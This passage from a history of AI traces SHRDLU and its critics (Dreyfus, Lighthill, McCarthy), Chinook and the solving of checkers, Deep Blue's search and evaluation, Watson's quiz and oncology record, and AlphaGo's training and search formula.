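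A program also has to combine such facts, so the difficulty grows faster than the number of facts. Ten facts can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, while a thousand can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Most of these combinations are irrelevant, but a program needs a way to avoid checking them all. In his lectures, Winograd reported that general theorem-proving programs, which treated all their facts alike, usually worked with fewer than a hundred facts. SHRDLU avoided much of the search because its procedures specified what to try next, but someone had to write those procedures for each new subject.

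Dave McDonald, Winograd's first research student, recalls on the website *SHRDLU resurrection* that Winograd rushed to get the program ready for his thesis defence. Winograd made some corrections directly in the machine-level code and never copied them into the original source. Students kept using the finished version, but it gradually stopped working properly as MIT changed the computer's operating system.

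### Winograd's later view

In a 1974 talk in Tokyo, Winograd himself said he would now do many things in SHRDLU very differently. He thought two faults were more basic than the missing features. The program had only the most primitive model of the person it was talking to. It also relied on grammar to propose a reading of a sentence and used meaning mainly to check it, whereas people use whichever clue helps most. He compared people to someone doing a jigsaw puzzle by colour at one moment and by shape at the next.

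Winograd later left AI to study how people use computers. According to Vendelø, Winograd said his conversations with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus influenced this change. In 1986 he and Fernando Flores published a book that criticised the idea that human intelligence works by manipulating symbols, as AI programs of that period did.

In the 2000 interview, Winograd said that he considered thinking a purely mechanical process in the brain, but he did not believe that when a person thinks about a dog, the brain activates something like a computer's symbol for "dog". He thought AI still lacked the basic science it needed, and he expected that science to come from biology and not from "more computer development". He said he saw no ultimate limits, but that there was still a great distance to go. A 2017 strategy+business profile, *Siri Who Is Terry Winograd*, attributes a more categorical conclusion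 to him, that computers alone could not possess true intelligence.

### Dreyfus on micro-worlds and the first-step fallacy

In the introduction to the 1979 edition of his book *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus argued that researchers could not get from micro-worlds to everyday life by enlarging them or joining them together. He agreed that the world of business and the world of the theatre are parts of everyday life, but he argued that each depends on a general understanding of human purposes that people bring to it from outside. A micro-world leaves that understanding out, so in his view it is not a small piece of the everyday world.

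Winograd told SHRDLU that the blue pyramid was his, and the program could afterwards list it among his possessions. But ownership affected only SHRDLU's answers to questions about owning, whereas among people it also affects who may use something, sell it or give it away. The procedure for grasping an object checked whether the hand could move it, but not who owned it. A programmer could add a rule about permission, but would then need rules about borrowing, emergencies and jokes.

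The main question is whether everyday knowledge divides into parts that programmers can build separately. Dreyfus's argument predicts SHRDLU's failure to grow, but that failure doesn't prove him right, because slow computers and the labour of writing procedures could have stopped the program even if the knowledge did divide neatly. His argument is also stronger against programs whose knowledge people write down piece by piece than against systems that learn.

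Dreyfus later attacked the reasoning that had made SHRDLU look promising. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with identifying the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that an early success lies on a continuous path to general intelligence, so that any improvement counts as progress toward it. Someone climbing a hill gets higher with every step but will not reach the sky. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made this the first of four fallacies in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Her examples of systems that people had described as first steps include Deep Blue and the language model GPT-3. Following Dreyfus, she named common sense as the obstacle that researchers keep meeting.

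The fallacy is to infer that an early success will lead to further progress, when only some do. A useful test for SHRDLU would have been to measure how much work it took to add a second subject, then a third. If each took less work than the one before, SHRDLU's early success might have led further. Winograd's description of his dictionary and procedures suggests that each new subject would have needed much the same work by hand, plus more to connect it to the others.

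Papert's best-known reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968), answers Dreyfus's earlier papers and predates his argument about micro-worlds. Papert accused him of inventing difficulties and mocked his suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. That is a fair complaint about predictions of what machines will never do, but it leaves open whether success in a micro-world carries over to anything else.

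Minsky and Papert came closest to answering that point when they defended simple theories in their progress report. They argued that people misjudge how far a simplified theory can go, as the success of Evans's program showed. But that program matched teenagers on one type of puzzle, and Dreyfus's objection was about moving from one type of problem to ordinary life.

### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI funding and wanted an outsider's opinion. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, who spent two months reading and consulting researchers. He finished his report in July 1972, and the council published it in 1973.

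Lighthill (1973), in *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, divided the field by purpose. He found respectable, if disappointing, progress in automating practical tasks and in modelling the brain and nervous system. He was much harsher about a third category, "building robots", which included programs that solved problems in "play" situations, such as a chessboard or a tabletop with blocks. He wrote that these programs worked "when and only when" their programmers had supplied substantial human knowledge about the particular problem.

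Chess was Lighthill's main example. After some twenty-five years of work, the best programs played like experienced amateurs at an English county club, and masters beat them easily. People had put their own chess skill into the evaluation function, so Lighthill thought the machine contributed mainly speed and reliability. The programs were this weak despite considerable resources, which computer chess had attracted because the big international computer makers wanted a spectacular victory over a strong human player. They hoped such a victory, which IBM got in 1997, would help them sell machines as replacements for human intellectual work.

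Lighthill judged applied AI against what ordinary engineers had achieved in the same period. A British company, Smith's Aviation, had used conventional control technology to build an automatic landing system for large aircraft. Before certifying it, the authorities had demanded evidence that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. AI research on speech recognition and translation had produced little despite large sums of money. An exception was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. Lighthill attributed its success to the detailed chemical knowledge in the program.

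Lighthill added a postscript on Winograd's thesis because it had persuaded some discouraged researchers that AI had a future. He called the thesis exceptionally good and thought it had changed the study of how people process language. But Winograd's program needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a few blocks. Lighthill expected the number of combinations to overwhelm the method if the subject were much wider.

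Lighthill's point about built-in knowledge counts against claims of general intelligence, but less against claims of usefulness, since a chemist does not care whether DENDRAL's knowledge came from people. British funding for AI research shrank in the years after his report.

### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, objected that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main scientific aim, which was to study how information and problem-solving are structured, whether the solver is a person, an animal or a machine. He thought chess and other experimental domains served to test ideas about this, so they should not be judged by their practical value.

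He also thought the comparison with aircraft was unfair. An automatic landing system receives radio signals that give its exact position, and lands on a straight runway that people keep clear. A system would need AI to land without radio aids on an unprepared dirt strip, which it would have to tell apart from roads and which might have cows or potholes on it. But the example also supports Lighthill's view, because engineers had made a difficult and valuable job safe for a machine by closing off its surroundings. A closed setting can therefore have great economic value if people can arrange the real world to match it.

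On built-in knowledge, McCarthy replied that Lighthill had overlooked how hard it is to represent facts about the world in a computer program. Researchers had made much progress with particular kinds of information, but they had no fully general method. Most believed they needed more progress in representing facts before machines could acquire much knowledge for themselves. McCarthy also had a £250 bet that a chess program would do better than amateur level by 1978. He lost it when the chess master David Levy beat the leading program in a match that year. McCarthy expected that master-level play would probably require programs to recognise general patterns on the board, but faster search contributed much more than he had foreseen.

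McCarthy's sharpest criticism was of his own field. He wrote that much AI work had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes a paper announcing it, often with no coherent account of how the program works. He complained that an AI newsletter printed computer chess tournament scores as though the programs were human players whose insides nobody could examine. He wanted to know why a program had missed the right move, what kind of position it had faced, and how a later program could recognise such positions. SHRDLU was among the better work of its time by this standard, because Winograd had described its mechanism closely enough for others to see where it would fail.

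### What language models changed

Language models have overcome the obstacle that stopped SHRDLU. Training on large amounts of text gives them usable information about almost any subject, so nobody has to write them a definition of furniture polish or a procedure for toolboxes. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test based on Winograd's examples of ambiguous pronouns, believing that a machine would need common sense to pass it. By 2019 programs built on language models were scoring above 90%. Kocijan and colleagues reviewed the results in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023) and concluded that the test had not been a good measure of common sense.

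Lighthill had reported a general view that it was unrealistic to expect broad systems that could learn and handle a large store of knowledge in the twentieth century. That view was right about the date, but his own expectation that AI would split into specialised branches of engineering and biology now looks mistaken. In 2000, Winograd correctly expected statistics and processing power to bring many successes, but he was wrong to think that computer development would not be enough for a larger advance.

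The critics' case against micro-worlds has held up better. Nobody produced a language model by expanding SHRDLU's blocks world or combining it with other micro-worlds. Dreyfus was therefore right that this approach would not lead to everyday language, though programs have since handled such language without the human upbringing and body he thought it required.

The blocks world has become a test for language models. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported in 2024 that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of a set of block-stacking problems. When they kept the rules the same but gave the actions and relations misleading names, such as "attack" for picking up a block, it solved 52.8%. SHRDLU's planning system did not have this weakness, since it would have worked the same way whatever Winograd had named its procedures. O1-preview is now old, and these figures do not describe current models.

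## Chinook, Deep Blue and Watson (1989–2011)

Chinook, a program from the University of Alberta, became world checkers champion in 1994, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997. Both programs used search methods that researchers had known since the 1950s. In 2011 another IBM system, Watson, beat two of the greatest champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. IBM then sold Watson to hospitals, which makes it a more direct test than Chinook or Deep Blue of whether a winning system can do paid work.

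### How Chinook played checkers

Schaeffer and his colleagues started Chinook in 1989 to study search in a simpler game than chess. The program used minimax with alpha-beta pruning. By 1992 it looked at least 19 half-moves ahead on average, and further along lines that seemed important. It scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of about two dozen terms, much as Samuel's program had.

Unlike Samuel, Chinook's developers set the weights by hand. They had tried neural networks and other automatic methods, and these played worse.

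Chinook also had an endgame database, which gave the exact result of each position instead of an estimate. The developers started with one-piece positions, which are wins for the side that owns the piece. In a position with two pieces, every line of play either leads to a one-piece position, whose result is known, or repeats forever, which is a draw. Once the two-piece results are complete, the same method works for three pieces, and so on. In 1992 the database covered about 40 billion positions, including every position with up to seven pieces and some with eight.

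Captures are compulsory in checkers, so the number of pieces falls quickly and the search soon reaches positions stored in the database. In most games Chinook could determine the final result within the first ten moves.

### The matches with Marion Tinsley

The world champion, Marion Tinsley, was a mathematics professor who lost only seven games in the last 45 years of his life, two of them to Chinook (Schaeffer, 1996).

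Schaeffer describes a game from a 1990 match in which he had just played Chinook's tenth move when Tinsley said, "You're going to regret that". Chinook searched twenty moves ahead and found an advantage, but it lost the game. It would have had to search sixty moves ahead to see that the tenth move was a mistake. Tinsley said of such judgements that he simply knew the right move, which Schaeffer attributed to decades of study.

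In 1990, Chinook qualified to challenge for the world title, but the American and English checkers federations refused to let a computer play for it. Tinsley resigned as champion and signed a contract to play Chinook anyway. The embarrassed federations then created a separate man-machine championship.

The match took place in London in August 1992. Chinook led by two wins to one until its team had to forfeit a drawn game, which levelled the score. Tinsley then won the 25th game. Sports Illustrated's *A Checkered Career* (1992) recounts that he settled the match by winning the 39th. He finished with four wins to Chinook's two, and 33 draws.

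For the rematch in Boston in August 1994, Chinook had a faster computer, a much larger opening book and a database of 148 billion positions. The first six games were draws. Tinsley then withdrew because of ill health, and doctors diagnosed cancer a few days later. He died the following April.

Chinook became the first program to hold a human world title in any game, but it won by forfeit, so nobody knows whether the 1994 program was better than Tinsley. Chinook defended the title in January 1995 against Don Lafferty, one of the strongest remaining players, with one win and 31 draws.

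### How researchers solved checkers

*Checkers is solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Grandmasters had long suspected this, and Bellman had expected an answer by 1975.

Researchers use "solved" in three senses. A game is ultra-weakly solved if they know the result of perfect play but not how to achieve it. It is weakly solved if they also have a strategy that achieves the result from the starting position, and strongly solved if they know the result of every position that can arise. Checkers is weakly solved. A program that follows the proof will never lose, but the proof may not show how to win if the opponent blunders.

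Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, far too many to examine. The researchers extended the endgame database to all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. They then only had to connect the starting position to the database and could skip most of the positions in between.

The opening moves show how. The squares have numbers, and Black moves first. Suppose Black moves from square 9 to square 13:

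1. White can reply from 22 to 17. Black then has to capture, and the resulting position is a draw, so White can get at least a draw.
2. White has six other replies. The researchers showed that Black can at least draw against each of them, without working out whether Black could do even better.
3. White therefore can't do better than a draw, and the opening is a draw.
4. Black has six other first moves. A draw is already available, so the only remaining question is whether any of them wins. One good White reply to each is enough to show that it doesn't.

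The proof needed only 19 of the roughly 300 ways to play the first three half-moves. It could also skip moves deeper in the tree, since a player who has a good enough move doesn't need to know the value of the others. The search forward from the start examined roughly 10^14 positions. Including the database, the proof covered about one in every 3.6 million positions in the game.

Solving checkers took 18 years, including a pause of about five years after 1996 because the problem was too hard for the computers of the time. The team had spent seven years building the database for eight pieces, but rebuilding it when they restarted in 2001 took only a month.

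*Checkers is solved* reports that an unnamed bioinformatics company used the project's methods for reading very large data sets quickly. Chinook's developers were struck by how much effort they had spent on such a simple domain, and wondered how much knowledge people would have to build in by hand for harder problems.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue descended from two chess machines built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, ChipTest and Deep Thought. In 1988 Deep Thought became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, and IBM soon hired part of its team.

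In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe the 1997 machine they designed, which had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 special chess chips. One processor searched the first few moves and passed the resulting positions to the other processors. The other processors searched a little further and passed their positions to the chips, which usually searched the last four or five half-moves and scored the result. Each chip included an eight-by-eight array of circuits, matching the chessboard, that worked out the possible moves. According to Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, the chips supplied most of the machine's computing power.

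Each of Deep Blue's chips could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so together they could in theory have examined about a billion. Coordinating so many processors wasted most of that capacity. The well-known figure of 200 million positions a second applies to quiet positions. Deep Blue averaged 126 million in searches of more than a minute during the 1997 match.

In three minutes, Deep Blue could examine every line of play to a depth of about 12 half-moves. Strong players calculate much further when moves are forced, so the designers made the program search some lines more deeply than others. Deep Blue tracked a credit for each player along every line. A player received credit for a forced move, meaning one much better than all the alternatives, and for some replies to threats. Once the credit reached two half-moves, the program used some of it to search further. A credit of 2.5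 added one half-move to the search and a credit of 3.25 added two, and the other player's credit fell by the same amount.

A single forced reply therefore changed the search little, but a series of them made it much deeper. In tests on a smaller version of the machine, the designers estimated that the longest lines reached about 40 half-moves. These extensions made the search roughly two half-moves shallower everywhere else.

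Deep Blue's evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features of a position, from simple ones, such as a particular piece on a particular square, to subtler ones, such as the value of a rook on a given column. The rook's value depended on which pawns stood in the way, whether enemy pieces guarded the far end, how central the column was and how close it ran to the enemy king. A pawn that could capture counted as only partly blocking the column, so a rook behind it got about half the value it would have on an open column. The designers considered this detail critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

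People set most of these values by hand, with advice from grandmasters. One automatic tool found features whose weights needed more thought, and another corrected the weights for pawns that shelter the king.

Deep Blue also used stored chess knowledge. Grandmasters, chiefly Joel Benjamin, had prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions. In positions outside the book, the program gave a bonus of up to half a pawn to moves that strong players had chosen in a collection of 700,000 games. For endings, it had the exact result of every position with five pieces or fewer. The endgame data made little difference against Kasparov, and none of the openings that the team had prepared for him came up in 1997.

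### The matches with Kasparov

Kasparov first played Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996, when it had 216 chips. The machine won the first game and the score was level after four, but Kasparov won the last two games and the match, 4–2. The team then redesigned the chips and doubled their number. Its members were satisfied with the search and spent most of the next year on the evaluation function.

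The rematch began in New York in May 1997, and Kasparov won the first game. In the second, he offered a pawn, expecting Deep Blue to take it as chess computers usually did. Deep Blue continued its attack instead, and Kasparov resigned. The next day, chess fans on the internet showed that he could have drawn. Hoekenga (2007) writes in *Mind over Machine* that Kasparov never recovered from this game. Kasparov hinted that a person had helped the machine and demanded printouts of its calculations, which IBM handed over only after the match. Nobody has produced any real evidence of cheating.

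Three draws followed. In the sixth game, Kasparov played his opening moves in the wrong order and resigned after Deep Blue's 19th move. Deep Blue won the match 3.5–2.5.

Six games are too few to show which player was stronger. If two players are equally strong and each game has a 50% chance of being drawn, each player has about a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. Don Dailey, who had worked on a rival chess program at MIT, told Hoekenga that "anything could have happened in that match". He accepted that computers had since become far stronger than people.

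Simon and Newell's deadline had passed thirty years before. McCarthy's prediction was more accurate. In *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (1989), he thought that known techniques and faster hardware could beat the champion within ten years. Other experts were still surprised. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, had told his students in 1996 that a computer would need many more years to beat the champion.

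### The dispute over what Deep Blue showed

In 1989 Kasparov said that if a computer could beat the world champion, it could also "read the best books in the world", write the best plays and know everything about history and people. He concluded that this was impossible. Deep Blue beat him in 1997 but could do none of those other things. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) notes that Deep Blue's designers avoided speculating about the future of AI. Some journalists did speculate, and the *Weekly Standard* titled its article on the match "Be Afraid".

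McCarthy accepted that the match was a feat of engineering but thought it had taught researchers too little. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a review of a book on computer chess, he compared computer chess to what genetics might have become if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. "We would have some science," he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

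He argued that tournament programmers had neglected abilities that programs would need for harder problems. These included discarding unpromising moves without searching them, noticing that a move is bad for the same reason as a similar move in a similar position, and dividing a position into parts to analyse separately. He asked readers to imagine chess on a board four times as wide. People would play it almost as well as ordinary chess because they could treat distant parts of the board separately, but a program that searched the whole position would face too many moves to look far ahead.

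Deep Blue's search was partly selective, although McCarthy criticised it as exhaustive. It extended some lines further than others and, as he acknowledged in a footnote, discarded some moves deep in the tree. But he was right that champion-level chess needed much less computation than Deep Blue used. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9.5 points out of 10 while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, less than one six-thousandth of Deep Blue's average speed. McCarthy had proposed tournaments with strict limits on computation to encourage this kind of progress.

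A different complaint was that Deep Blue was not intelligent at all because it searched blindly. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) called this a fallacy. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that single neurons are not intelligent either. If a grandmaster's skill came from unconsciously comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier, people would call it insight, but a computer making the same comparisons would look mechanical to them.

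McDermott still thought Deep Blue was far too narrow to deserve much credit. It could not pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. He called it "a little bit" intelligent. His argument is a good reply to people who dismiss a machine because they can see how it works, but it gives no reason to expect a chess machine to be good at anything else.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder (1997) tried to explain that narrowness in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*. He distinguished formal intelligence, which works in closed domains with exact rules, from common sense, which people need wherever anything might turn out to be relevant. Deep Blue had only formal intelligence. Van Gelder expected machines to acquire common sense eventually but thought it "may well take centuries". His main example of common sense was ordinary conversation, which language models mastered within about 25 years.

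### Whether a task stops being AI once a machine can do it

IBM's website for the match said in its list of frequently asked questions that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Korf objected to this in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, shortly before the rematch. He pointed out that alpha-beta search with an evaluation function was one of the oldest techniques in AI, and that computer chess was older than the term "artificial intelligence". IBM's answer made sense only if AI meant imitating human thought.

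Korf thought IBM was avoiding a label with a bad reputation, which the field had earned partly through broken promises. Van Gelder suggested another motive, that IBM did not want the public to see it as Dr Frankenstein.

Korf saw a wider pattern in which successful branches of AI, such as speech recognition and computer vision, became separate fields whose researchers no longer used the name. That left AI "only with its failures" and with new work that had yet to prove itself. Henry Lieberman of MIT similarly complained to Hoekenga that reading printed text was once a hard problem in AI, but people stopped thinking of it as AI when the software came free with every scanner. By then Korf was less worried. He compared AI to the "natural philosophy" of Newton's time, which had divided into physics, biology and other sciences without harm.

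The complaint is fair when people redefine intelligence only to exclude a machine, but they may also change their minds because they have learned something. Kasparov had assumed that a machine that could beat him could do almost anything, and Deep Blue proved him wrong. After that, it was reasonable to treat chess as weaker evidence of general ability. Many people responded by narrowing what they meant by thinking, as Shannon had foreseen.

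Deep Blue also gave researchers a standard of comparison. In *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies*, DeCoste (1997) argued that anyone proposing a more complex method now had to show what it added. This argument doesn't depend on whether Deep Blue was intelligent.

### What carried over from Deep Blue

The chess chips could only play chess. The rest of the hardware was an IBM RS/6000 SP, a general-purpose parallel computer, and most of its technology had moved from business to chess. Bartholomew, Greengard and colleagues, in *Thomas J. Watson Research Center, IBM Corp., Yorktown Heights, N.Y.*, point out that IBM had not developed the RS/6000 SP to beat Kasparov and that similar systems were already running at more than 2,800 sites.

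Hoekenga describes the IBM supercomputers that later modelled nuclear explosions and the climate as descendants of Deep Blue's product line. Crediting chess for them would require evidence that IBM would have built them later, or less well, without the match.

Search methods have a better claim to being useful outside games. *Checkers is solved* says that the search techniques of the previous two decades had helped with optimisation, planning and bioinformatics, but it gives no measurements. The clearest example is Cilk, a language that makes parallel computers easier to program. While developing it, Charles Leiserson's group at MIT tested it with a chess program, one of Deep Blue's competitors. Chess was a demanding test because some branches of the search tree take much longer to search than others. Researchers later used Cilk for linear algebra and biological modelling, although the chess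 program itself had no other use.

IBM makes broader claims. Its company history page, *Deep Blue*, says that others have applied the machine's architecture "widely in financial modeling" and that it also influenced data mining and drug development. The page names no bank, drug or customer, and gives no figures for savings. Deep Blue's three main developers moved on to financial modelling and data mining after the match, which gives the claims some support. However, this shows that they took their skills with them, not that the chess machine's design was useful in finance.

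Publicity is the best-documented benefit to IBM. The company estimated that people had seen or heard about Deep Blue more than three billion times, including repeat exposures. Publicity was the motive Lighthill had attributed to computer makers.

Deep Blue's victory made it harder for other chess teams to continue. Leiserson told Hoekenga that his group had always struggled to find sponsors and that finding them became nearly impossible after 1997. The group disbanded its chess team. IBM retired Deep Blue and never gave Kasparov another match.

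### How Watson answered quiz questions

*Jeopardy!* is far less closed than chess because its clues can concern almost any subject, and many contain puns or indirect descriptions. Contestants race to buzz in, and a wrong answer loses as much money as a right one wins, so they have to judge how sure they are.

Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, describe the system they designed at IBM. It worked in these steps:

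1. It analysed the clue to find out what kind of answer was wanted, such as a person or a city.
2. It searched a large store of encyclopedias, news articles and other texts and drew up a list of possible answers, often several hundred.
3. It looked for passages that supported each possible answer and scored them with many separate tests.
4. It combined the scores into a level of confidence, using weights learned from past clues with known answers.
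5. It pressed the buzzer if its confidence in the best answer was high enough.

One of the paper's examples is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". Watson's list of possible answers included Nixon, and its stored text included a sentence saying that Ford had pardoned Nixon on that date. One test counted the important words that the clue and the sentence shared, another compared their word order, and a third compared their grammar. Grammar matters here because the sentence names two presidents and only Nixon received the pardon. No test was reliable by itself, but Watson had learned how much weight to give each.

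In the televised match, Watson ran on 2,880 processor cores and took a few seconds to process a clue. A single processor would have needed about two hours.

In February 2011 Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter over two games, winning $77,147 to Jennings's $24,000 and Rutter's $21,600. Its best-known mistake came in the category "U.S. Cities", on a clue describing a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. Watson answered Toronto instead of Chicago, but its confidence was low and it had bet only $947.

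*Jeopardy!* suited Watson because the answers almost always came from a list of known names. Chu-Carroll and Fan, two members of the Watson team, reported in 2011 that about 95% of the answers they examined were titles of Wikipedia articles. Every past clue also came with an official answer that developers could use to train and check the system.

### Watson in cancer care

IBM announced plans to use Watson in medicine almost immediately after the broadcast. IBM and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York developed Watson for Oncology, which ranked possible treatments for a patient and listed supporting articles. IBM also worked with the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston on a separate adviser, starting with leukaemia.

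The University of Texas System, which runs MD Anderson, published an audit of that project in 2016. The hospital had paid outside firms about $62 million, including $39.2 million to IBM, and doctors were not using the adviser to treat patients. The adviser had been designed for the hospital's old patient-record system, and nobody had adapted it to the new one. The audit documents an expensive failure, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the medical advice, because the auditors examined contracts and payments and explicitly gave no opinion on whether the technology worked.

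Studies of Watson for Oncology compared its advice with the decisions of local doctors. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) studied 638 breast cancer cases at a hospital in Bengaluru, India. Watson's recommendations agreed with those of the hospital's specialists in 93% of cases, after the specialists had reconsidered the cases in which they first disagreed. Lee and colleagues (2018) found agreement in only 49% of 656 patients with colon cancer in South Korea.

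Neither figure shows whether patients did better. When Watson's recommendation matches the specialists', it may add little to what they already know, and when the two differ, either may be right. The health news site STAT reported in 2017 that IBM had published no study of the system's effect on patients.

The next year STAT described internal IBM documents that criticised Watson for "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. According to the documents, the developers had trained the system on a small number of invented patients, with treatments chosen by a few Sloan Kettering specialists. In one test case, Watson recommended giving an invented patient with severe bleeding a drug that can cause serious bleeding. STAT found no report that the advice had harmed a real patient.

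These problems arose because a clinic differs from a quiz. A *Jeopardy!* clue contains everything a contestant needs to identify the answer, but a patient's history is scattered across notes, scans and test results, some of them missing or out of date. Each clue also has an official answer, whereas cancer specialists often disagree and the result of a treatment may not be clear for years. The developers therefore used the preferences of one hospital's doctors in place of an official answer. Those preferences did not always suit other countries, where patients might have different illnesses or the health system might not pay for the same drugs.

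Watson's method of weighing many kinds of evidence may still have been sound, but it needed thousands of reliable examples to learn the weights. Jeopardy! had supplied these almost for free, but medicine did not. IBM spent about $4 billion buying companies to build its Watson health business. In January 2022 it agreed to sell much of that business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

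## How AlphaGo and its successors learned to win (1992–2019)

Nearly twenty years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, computers still played Go only at amateur level, although its rules are simpler than those of chess. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They capture stones by surrounding them and score points for the empty space their stones enclose.

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, and its successors became even stronger without studying any human games. These programs learned far more on their own than Deep Blue had. But they needed exact rules and millions of practice games, and researchers later found that very weak players could beat a similar program by leading it into positions it misjudged.

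### Why chess methods failed at Go

A Go player has many more moves to choose from than a chess player. Canaan and colleagues put the number at roughly 300 per position, compared with the 38 that Ensmenger assumed for chess. A full search four half-moves deep would reach 8.1 billion positions (300^4) in Go, about 3,900 times as many as in chess. Alpha-beta pruning with perfect move ordering would reduce that ratio to about 62.

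Programmers also lacked a good evaluation function. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by counting pieces. Go stones are all alike, and a stone's value depends on whether the opponent can eventually capture its group. This may take dozens of moves to settle and may depend on stones across the board. Nobody managed to write rules for judging this reliably.

From 2006, programmers got around this problem with Monte Carlo tree search. In the basic form of the method, the program plays many quick games from the current position to the end, choosing moves largely at random, and counts how often each side wins. It spends more time on moves that have done well so far. *Learning to Play* describes how strange this seemed to researchers used to minimax, because the search deliberately leaves some moves unexamined. The method raised Go programs to strong amateur level, where they stayed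 for years.

### TD-Gammon and the Atari games

Gerald Tesauro of IBM had already shown in backgammon that a program could learn its own evaluation function. His program, TD-Gammon (1992), estimated the chance of winning with a neural network trained on games the program played against itself. If the network gave one side a 60% chance of winning and then 70% a move later, training raised the earlier estimate a little. At the end of the game, the actual result replaced the later estimate.

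Samuel's checkers program had also learned by adjusting its estimate of a position to match its estimates of later positions, but it could only change the weights of terms that Samuel had written. TD-Gammon's network could form its own combinations of features, though Tesauro added some expert knowledge to the versions that played champions.

In 1991 and 1992, three versions of TD-Gammon played more than a hundred games against some of the world's best players. According to Canaan and colleagues, the last version lost a 40-game series to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. TD-Gammon also changed how people play. After certain opening rolls, it separated its two rearmost pieces, while experts favoured a riskier move. Later computer analysis supported the program's choice, which is now standard.

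Tesauro suggested robot control and financial trading as further uses. But he warned that success there might be limited, because a program would have little data and no exact model of each action's effects.

DeepMind's first widely reported result was a 2013 program that learned to play video games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console, using only the pixels on the screen and the score. DeepMind trained the program with reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes actions leading to reward more likely. A neural network estimated how many points each joystick action would eventually bring. The program usually took the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tried a random one. It then corrected its estimate using the points it received and its estimate for the next screen.

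This first version learned seven games, three at an expert level (Quanta Magazine, *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World*, 2018). In 2015 Mnih and colleagues reported in *Nature* that an improved version had learned 49 games and reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score in 29 of them. DeepMind used the same design and settings for every game but trained a new network for each.

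### How AlphaGo learned to judge moves

AlphaGo combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, explain that one network narrowed the search to promising moves and another shortened it by estimating the winner before the end of the game. DeepMind built the system in stages:

1. It trained a "policy network" on about 30 million moves from games between strong human players. Given a position, the network assigned each legal move a probability. Its top choice matched the human move 57% of the time, against a previous record of 44%.
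2. It improved a copy of this network through self-play. The copy played 1.28 million games in a day against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves of the winning side more likely.
3. It trained a "value network" on 30 million positions from self-play games. Given a position, this network estimated which player would win, so it did the job of the evaluation function that nobody had been able to write.
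4. It trained a small, fast policy network to play out the rest of a game during the search. Its top choice matched the human move only 24% of the time, but it took two millionths of a second, about 1,500 times less than the large network.

The self-play stage made a large difference. *Learning to Play* reports that the policy network trained only on human games, playing without search, won 11% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source Go program. After self-play, it won 85%.

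AlphaGo still relied on human knowledge of Go. Besides the positions of the stones, its networks received facts that its designers had chosen, such as how many stones a move would capture and whether a group could escape a common capturing sequence called a ladder.

### How AlphaGo searched

Each simulation in AlphaGo's search started from the current position and followed the tree of moves it had examined so far. At every position on the way, it took the move with the highest score under this formula:

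score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here a is a possible move. Q(a) is the average result of earlier simulations that went through that move, expressed here as a winning rate between 0 and 1. P(a) is the probability the policy network assigned to the move. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position. The constant c, which AlphaGo set to 5, controls how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried.

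Suppose 10,000 simulations have passed through a position, so √N is 100. With invented figures for two of the moves, the scores are:

| Move | Q(a) | P(a) | N(a) | Second part of the formula | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.40 | 7,999 | 5 × 0.40 × 100 / 8,000 = 0.025 | 0.575 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 199 | 5 × 0.05 × 100 / 200 = 0.125 | 0.625 |

Move A has the better average, and the policy network gives it a much higher probability. But the search has tried B so rarely that B gets the next simulation. If B's average stays at 0.50, its score falls below A's after about 135 more simulations of B. If those simulations go well, B's average rises and the search keeps returning to it. A low probability from the policy network therefore delays the search from trying a move but doesn't rule the move out.

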